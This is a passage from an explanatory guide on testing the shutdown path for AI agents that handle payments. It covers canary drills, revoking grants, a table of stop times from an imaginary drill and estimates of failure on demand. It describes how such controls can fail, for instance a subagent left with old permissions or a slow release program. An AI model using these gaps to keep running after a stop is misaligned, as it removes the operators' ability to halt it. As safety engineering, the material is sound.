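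6. Keep watching until the longest payment hold has passed and the scheduled job should have run.
7. Reconnect the missing gateway, and check that it refuses the old grant.
8. Restart the canary under a new grant, and check that no old instruction runs and no payment goes out twice.

The most important result is the time from the wrong payment to the last effect anywhere. In an imaginary drill, the clerk presses the button after 90 seconds, and the results are as follows:

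| Place | Last effect after the button | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | Pass |
| Mail server | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | Pass |
| Payment queue, cut off | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | Pass, through the broad switch |
| Release program | 41 seconds | 5 seconds | Fail |

The time to last effect is 131 seconds. At the earlier loss rate of $400 a second, a real fault would have cost $52,400. Averaging the times for the four places would understate the loss, because money continues to leave through the slowest one until it stops.

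The broad switch also blocks the real agents temporarily, so the company should run the drill at a quiet time, with someone ready to restore service. A canary can pass the test when a real agent would fail, perhaps because an administrator set the canary's permissions correctly but forgot a new subagent's. The company therefore needs to stop its real agents occasionally too.

| Test | How often | Share of hidden faults it adds |
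|---|---|---|
| Revoke one canary token and try a call | Daily, and after every relevant change | 60% |
| Full canary drill | Weekly | 30% |
| Clerk stops and restarts the real agents | Quarterly | 10% |

With these invented shares, if the path developed one fault every two years on average, its probability of failure on demand would be about 0.8 percent. More than three-quarters of that would come from faults that only the quarterly test finds.

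When a drill fails, the company should pause the agents that depend on the broken part, or put another block in place, until a repeat drill succeeds. It should also count the fault. Three hidden faults in the first year would be six times the assumed rate and would raise the estimate to about 5 percent. Stopping the real agents every month instead of every quarter would lower it to about 2.4 percent. But as Lundteigen warns, more frequent tests only compensate for an unreliable part, so the company should also find out why the faults occurred and consider replacing whatever keeps failing.
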